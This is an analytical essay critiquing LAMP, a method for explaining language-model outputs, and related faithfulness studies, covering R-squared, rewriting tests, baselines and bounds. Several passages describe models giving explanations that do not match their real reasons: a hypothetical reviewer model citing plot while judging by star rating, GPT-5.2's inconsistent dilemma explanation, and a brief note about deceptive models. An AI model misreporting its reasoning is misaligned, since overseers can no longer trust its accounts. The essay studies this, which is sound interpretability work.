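R-squared on the points used for fitting is a poor way to judge a radius. *4.3 Bandwidth selection* shows that in curve fitting, choosing the width with the smallest error on the fitted data always drives the width towards zero, because the curve can then pass through every point. Likewise, a LAMP surrogate left with only six points would have an R-squared of 1, whatever the model's outputs were.

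The usual remedy is to predict each point from a fit that leaves it out. This requires no new queries or regressions, because dividing a point's error in the original fit by one minus the point's weight in its own prediction gives the leave-one-out error. In a surrogate with six coefficients and 50 points, that weight averages 0.12, so the squared errors grow by roughly 29%. LAMP's best average R-squared, 0.42, would fall to about 0.25, and its worst, 0.16, would fall below zero. Chen and colleagues could calculate these scores from the outputs they already have. They could also discard the same number of points at random to see how much of the gain depends on which points they discard.

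Leaving out one point at a time still scores each surrogate on its own window, which makes radii hard to compare. A proper comparison needs new queries. The experimenter could let each weight vary by up to 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, send 50 queries in matched pairs at each setting, and fit a surrogate with a constant term to each batch. A separate batch of 50 would supply the estimates for the LAMP formula, and another 50 queries at the resulting radius would give a fifth surrogate. All five would predict the model's outputs for the same 50 held-out sets of weights, with those outputs averaged over four repeats to reduce noise.

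The held-out points have to come from the neighbourhood the explanation is supposed to describe. The experimenter has to choose that neighbourhood before seeing the scores, because a surrogate fitted at 10% has an advantage on test points within 10%. The whole test takes 500 queries per text, or about 12 seconds at the 1.2 seconds per batch of 50 that Chen and colleagues report.

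## Whether a better fit makes a more faithful explanation

LAMP's R-squared values measure how well each surrogate reproduces the outputs it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the surrogates could predict the model's answers to rewritten texts. LAMP did better than most of the alternatives, but a surrogate with useless coefficients could have done well too. Other comparisons in the paper, and three studies from 2026, suggest that a better fit does not reliably improve predictions, and that an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without giving the real reasons for it.

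### The rewriting test

Changing a weight in a prompt is informative only if it corresponds to some change in the text. Chen and colleagues checked this by asking a language model to rewrite each text so that the five factors would have different weights. In the *Play Dead* review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging", and a town "full of nut jobs" became one "brimming with eccentric and unhinged characters".

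The model under study then read the rewritten text and returned a new probability $p$, along with new weights for the factors. The original surrogate converted those weights into a prediction $\hat p$, and the score was

$$(p-\hat p)^2,$$

where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Chen and colleagues call this a Brier score. Brier's original score compares a forecast with what actually happened, whereas this one compares the surrogate's prediction with the model's answer. A surrogate can therefore score well on a review that the model misjudges.

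Suppose the surrogate for *Play Dead* has a coefficient of −0.10 for the dull story, and the model lowers that factor's weight from 0.60 to 0.30 after the rewrite. The surrogate's prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.13. If the model returns 0.20, the squared error is 0.0049.

The weights may not show the effect of the rewriting, because a weight gives a factor's importance but not its direction. Once the story is "somewhat engaging", the model could report the same weight for it as before, even though the story now counts in the film's favour. The surrogate would then predict no change even though the probability had risen.

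Chen and colleagues checked that the rewritten texts stayed close to the originals. They measured similarity with the language model BERT, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The average distance between the old and new weights ranged from 0.011 to 0.217. For three of the four models, the distances for hate speech match those for film reviews to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

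They take a distance below $r\sqrt{d}$ to mean that a text is still inside the window they drew the perturbations from. This limit is too loose, because it is the distance to the window's corners. With five factors and a radius of 0.25, the limit is 0.56, so a text would pass even if one weight shifted by 0.50, which is twice the radius. Neither check shows whether the weights moved in the direction the rewriting was supposed to produce.

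### The guess that nothing changed

Chen and colleagues compared LAMP with guessing 0.5 for every text and with guessing the mean of the surrogate's predictions. LAMP's error was lower than both for every model and task. However, the table's error of 0.3646 for guessing 0.5 must be wrong, because the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error of that guess cannot exceed 0.25.

A harder baseline to beat would be the guess that rewriting a review leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose the model's output is 0.95 for half the reviews and 0.05 for the other half, and rewriting shifts each output up or down by 0.05 at random. Guessing 0.5 every time gives an average squared error of 0.205, about 80 times the 0.0025 from guessing no change. A surrogate would always guess no change if its coefficients were zero and its constant were the model's output for the original review.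 Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.99 with the model's outputs for the rewritten reviews.

LAMP's published correlations are therefore less impressive than they look. They range from 0.703 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on controversial prompts to 0.988 for Mistral Large on hate speech. A correlation of 0.988 means the predictions account for 98% of the variance between texts, but around a single text, Mistral's surrogates for hate speech account for only 20% on average. Most of the success between texts probably comes from knowing the model's original output, which requires no explanation.

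Chen and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they averaged the surrogate's predictions separately for each text or over all the texts. A separate mean for each text would be a strong baseline because it would be close to the original output, while a mean over all the texts would be nearly as weak as guessing 0.5. A more useful score would be the share of the no-change error that the surrogate removes. In the example, a surrogate with an error of 0.0020 would remove a fifth of the no-change error.

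### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

The published version adds three established methods to the comparison: LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which explains a decision with an if-then rule. LAMP had the lower error in most cases, but SHAP did better for two of the four models on film reviews. LIME's error was far larger than LAMP's, even though its R-squared averaged 0.32 over the twelve pairings of model and task, compared with 0.26 for LAMP.

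The LIME baseline was at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues gave LIME one feature per word, so a review with 150 different words has 150 coefficients to estimate, plus a constant. Fifty queries, the number LAMP uses, are too few to determine them. A penalty or a limit on the number of words can constrain the fit, but it cannot supply the missing information. If each of the fifty queries deletes about half the words at random, the deletions of an important word will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with those of some irrelevant word. LIME will often attribute part of the important word's effect to the irrelevant one.

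Rewriting also suits LAMP's features better than LIME's. When "somewhat engaging" replaces "thoroughly uninteresting", LIME can represent the loss of the two old words but has no coefficients for the two new ones. LAMP uses new weights that the model produces after processing the rewritten text. Anchors has a different problem because its rules apply only to some inputs and give a label, so getting a probability for every rewritten text requires an extra convention.

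SHAP also uses words as features, yet it beat LAMP in two cases. One possible reason is that SHAP's contributions must add up to the model's output for the original text, whereas LIME's surrogate can be wrong even for that text. Matching the original output is a large advantage on a test where most outputs barely change. The comparison supports the modest claim that five factors are easier to learn from 50 queries than one coefficient per word. A fairer comparison would give LIME several hundred queries or let it use whole sentences as features.

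### A higher R-squared and a larger error

Chen and colleagues also compared LAMP with integrated gradients, which calculates each word's contribution by adding up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. This method requires access to the model's internals, so they used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the hate-speech data. A smaller model picked the six most influential tokens (words or parts of words) for each label. Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the numbers that represent those tokens inside the model, recalculated the contributions, and fitted a linear surrogate to predict the output from those contributions.

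| Model | Method | Average R-squared | Squared error on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LAMP | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | LAMP | 0.37 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-14B | Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.022 |

LAMP had a higher R-squared than integrated gradients on both models, but also a higher error. LAMP's error on Qwen3-14B is equivalent to missing the model's probability by about 0.33 every time.

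The differences in error are not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.23 and 0.13, but the samples were small. If both methods were tested on the same number of texts, the published figures imply about 29 texts for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. The standard deviation of LAMP's errors on Qwen3-8B was 0.134, nearly four times their mean, so a few very bad predictions must have caused most of the error. A single text with a squared error of 0.7, where the surrogate confidently predicts the wrong verdict, would account for most of both the mean and the standard deviation.

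Chen and colleagues attribute the lower error of integrated gradients to the extra information it uses. That information may include part of the output the surrogate was supposed to predict. The contributions of all the tokens in a text add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the blank input, so the surrogate received part of the output if Chen and colleagues recalculated the contributions for each rewritten text.

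R-squared and squared error can disagree even on the same sample, because R-squared also depends on how much the outputs vary. They can disagree more when the error is measured on rewritten texts, because R-squared is still measured on the perturbed prompts.

### Coefficients that people expect

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the coefficients had the signs people would expect. For example, praise for an actor should make a review more likely to be positive. They added 13 published case reports in gastroenterology. Three specialists judged how each finding bore on the possible diagnoses without knowing the actual one. The table shows how often the coefficients matched these expectations.

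| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hate speech | Gastroenterology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.840 | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0.697 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.700 | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.624 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Large | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.640 | 0.461 |

The physicians agreed with each other at a rate of 0.635. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude scored higher, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these models' coefficients match each physician better than the physicians match one another. However, 13 cases with five factors each would give only 65 coefficients per model and a standard error of about 0.06, so neither difference is convincing.

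The other three tasks have similar problems. Ten of their twelve scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that people usually judged 50 coefficients, or ten texts. If the only possible directions are positive and negative, guessing would score about 0.50, and a score based on 50 coefficients would have to reach 0.66 to differ significantly from guessing at the 5% level. Five of the twelve scores are lower than that. On hate speech, Claude scores 0.68 and Mistral 0.64, a difference of only two coefficients in 50, yet Chen and colleagues link Claude's lead to its reputation for safety.

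There is some evidence that a better fit makes an explanation more faithful. Across the twelve pairings of these three tasks with the models, the correlation between average R-squared and agreement is 0.83. Noise could explain this, because a noisy fit can easily give a small coefficient the wrong sign. But the correlation falls to 0.39 without GPT-4.1-mini's results for film reviews and controversial prompts, which are the highest on both measures.

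In any case, these ratings measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

### Self-consistency

In LAMP, the model under study supplies the factors, the weights and the probabilities. For each rewritten text, it outputs a new probability and new weights. A low error therefore shows that the weights and probabilities vary together, but not that the factors caused the probability.

The order of the reply makes this worse, because LAMP's standard prompt for collecting factors puts the probability before the weights. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so it can produce weights that fit the probability it has already written. If Chen and colleagues used the same format for the rewritten texts, the surrogate may have partly recovered the probability from weights that the model had derived from that same probability.

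Suppose a model judges film reviews entirely by the star rating in the last line but always cites plot and acting in its explanations. Whenever the rating is high, it gives the praise in the review a large weight and the complaints a small one. A LAMP surrogate would predict the model's answers well because the weights and the probability both depend on the rating, so the model would be self-consistent even though its explanation was unfaithful.

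Chen and colleagues say in both the May 2025 version and the published version that they are not testing faithfulness. In the May 2025 version, they describe their goal as seeing whether the model behaves consistently when its stated reasons change, rather than whether those reasons are the true causes. Yet that version's conclusion presents the rewriting test as confirmation that the stated factors are "bona-fide control dials", which is too strong. Confirming this would require changing one factor while holding everything else fixed, but the text, the weights and the probability all changed together. That version also compared LAMP's errors on rewritten texts only with those of the simple guesses. In the published version, SHAP sometimes does better than LAMP, and integrated gradients has a lower error on rewritten texts. These results support a more cautious conclusion.

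### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A stricter test would predict the model's answer to a changed input from its original explanation, without asking it for new weights. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' explanations were ordinary text, without coefficients.

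They gave each model a description of a person and asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. They then took a similar person from the same data set, who differed in at most two features. Another model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer for the new person, once with the original explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

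$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is one third. LAMP's rewriting test lacks this baseline of prediction without an explanation.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with scores between 11% and 37%. The average score across models ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on a diabetes data set. Random variation in the models' answers limits the score but does not explain most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while the actual score was 36%.

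Explanations kept much of their benefit even when a different model wrote them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The average score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain. An outside model has no access to the first model's reasoning, so the replacements presumably helped by supplying general considerations, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease. Models' own explanations still scored slightly higher in every family, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

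For the individual models that Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The size of the change matters in this test too. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features, while using a very different case mostly tests the predictor's knowledge of the model's beliefs about the world. They limited the changes to two features and reached the same conclusion when they varied the limit. Their scores are averages over cases where the models had no obvious incentive to deceive, so they provide little assurance about a deceptive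 model.

### Same answers, different reasons

Models whose outputs agree closely can also differ in how they produce them. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models across seven settings. In 360 of 385 comparisons, the models agreed more on answers than on the effects of deletions. For yes-or-no reading questions, they also split the results by the correct answer. The table gives the median squared correlations between models.

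| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When all the questions are pooled, two models' answers can correlate highly just because both models separate the true cases from the false ones. LAMP's correlations across texts have the same weakness. Within the true cases or the false cases alone, most of the gap between the columns disappears, and for questions that both models answer correctly, the gap reverses. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal only as a useful diagnostic, because selecting questions that both models got right also narrows the range of their outputs, which tends to lower the correlation.

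Agreement on answers is a poor substitute for measuring agreement on reasons. Even in the most favourable row, one model's response to a deletion leaves 44% of the variance in the other's response unexplained. The evidence does not, however, establish that models always agree less on reasons than on answers.

Similar internal behaviour was no better a guide. Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model connects the words in its input, had a median squared correlation of 0.904 between open models. But one model's average attention to a sentence typically explained only 0.2% of the variance in the effects of deleting that sentence from another model's prompt.

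### When fidelity does give a guarantee

Under certain conditions, a good fit limits one kind of error in an explanation. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) consider models whose features are each −1 or +1 and whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A linear explanation assigns each feature a weight, and at most $k$ of the weights in the list $w$ can be nonzero. The surrogate must also match the model exactly at the explained point $x$, so that $w\cdot x=f(x)$, a requirement they call anchoring.

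In one of their examples, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. The explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. A reader would expect other customers with the same debt ratio and credit history to get a similar rate. The relevance error measures how far this expectation fails. It is the average of

$$\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2$$

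over inputs $z$ for which the surrogate gives the same output as for $x$. The fidelity error is the average of $\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z-f(z)\bigr)^2$ over the whole neighbourhood.

To draw a neighbour, one flips each feature independently with probability $q$. Koriche and colleagues prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \le \frac{\text{fidelity error}}{(1-q)^k}.$$

The proof uses anchoring, which makes the surrogate's output at $x$ equal to $f(x)$. The two kinds of squared error are therefore identical on every input where the surrogate's output matches its output at $x$. The fidelity error also includes the errors on all other inputs, which are non-negative, so it is at least the relevance error multiplied by the probability of drawing an input where the outputs match. That probability is at least $(1-q)^k$, the chance that none of the features in the explanation flips.

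With five features, the relevance error is at most 1.3 times the fidelity error if each feature flips about 5% of the time. The factor rises to 1.9 if each flips about 12% of the time, and to 4.8 at about 27%, so a narrower neighbourhood gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee is useful because sampling gives a good estimate of the fidelity error, whereas Koriche and colleagues also prove that minimising the relevance error directly is computationally intractable for neural networks in general.

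The guarantee does not cover LAMP. Its weights vary continuously, so the chance that a random perturbation leaves the surrogate's output exactly unchanged is zero, and the bound would require dividing by zero. LIME's text features are binary, but its surrogate need not match the model at the explained point. In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their methods because it did not have to match the model there. Their methods still had the lower relevance error.

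R-squared is also the wrong measure of fit for this purpose, because the bound uses the squared error itself. On a nearly flat surface, an explanation that contains only a constant has an R-squared of about zero but a tiny fidelity error. The bound therefore gives it a strong guarantee, which is appropriate because the output hardly changes when the features change.

A misleading explanation can have a low relevance error. Suppose a model has two features and returns the first, so $f(z)=z_1$, and the explained point is $(1,1)$. An explanation with weights of 0.5 on both features satisfies the anchoring requirement. Its relevance error is zero because the surrogate outputs 1 only when both features are 1, and the model also returns 1 there. But the explanation gives half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores. The fidelity error reflects this mistake. It is 0.125 if all four combinations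 of the features are equally likely, and it would be zero if all the weight were on the first feature.
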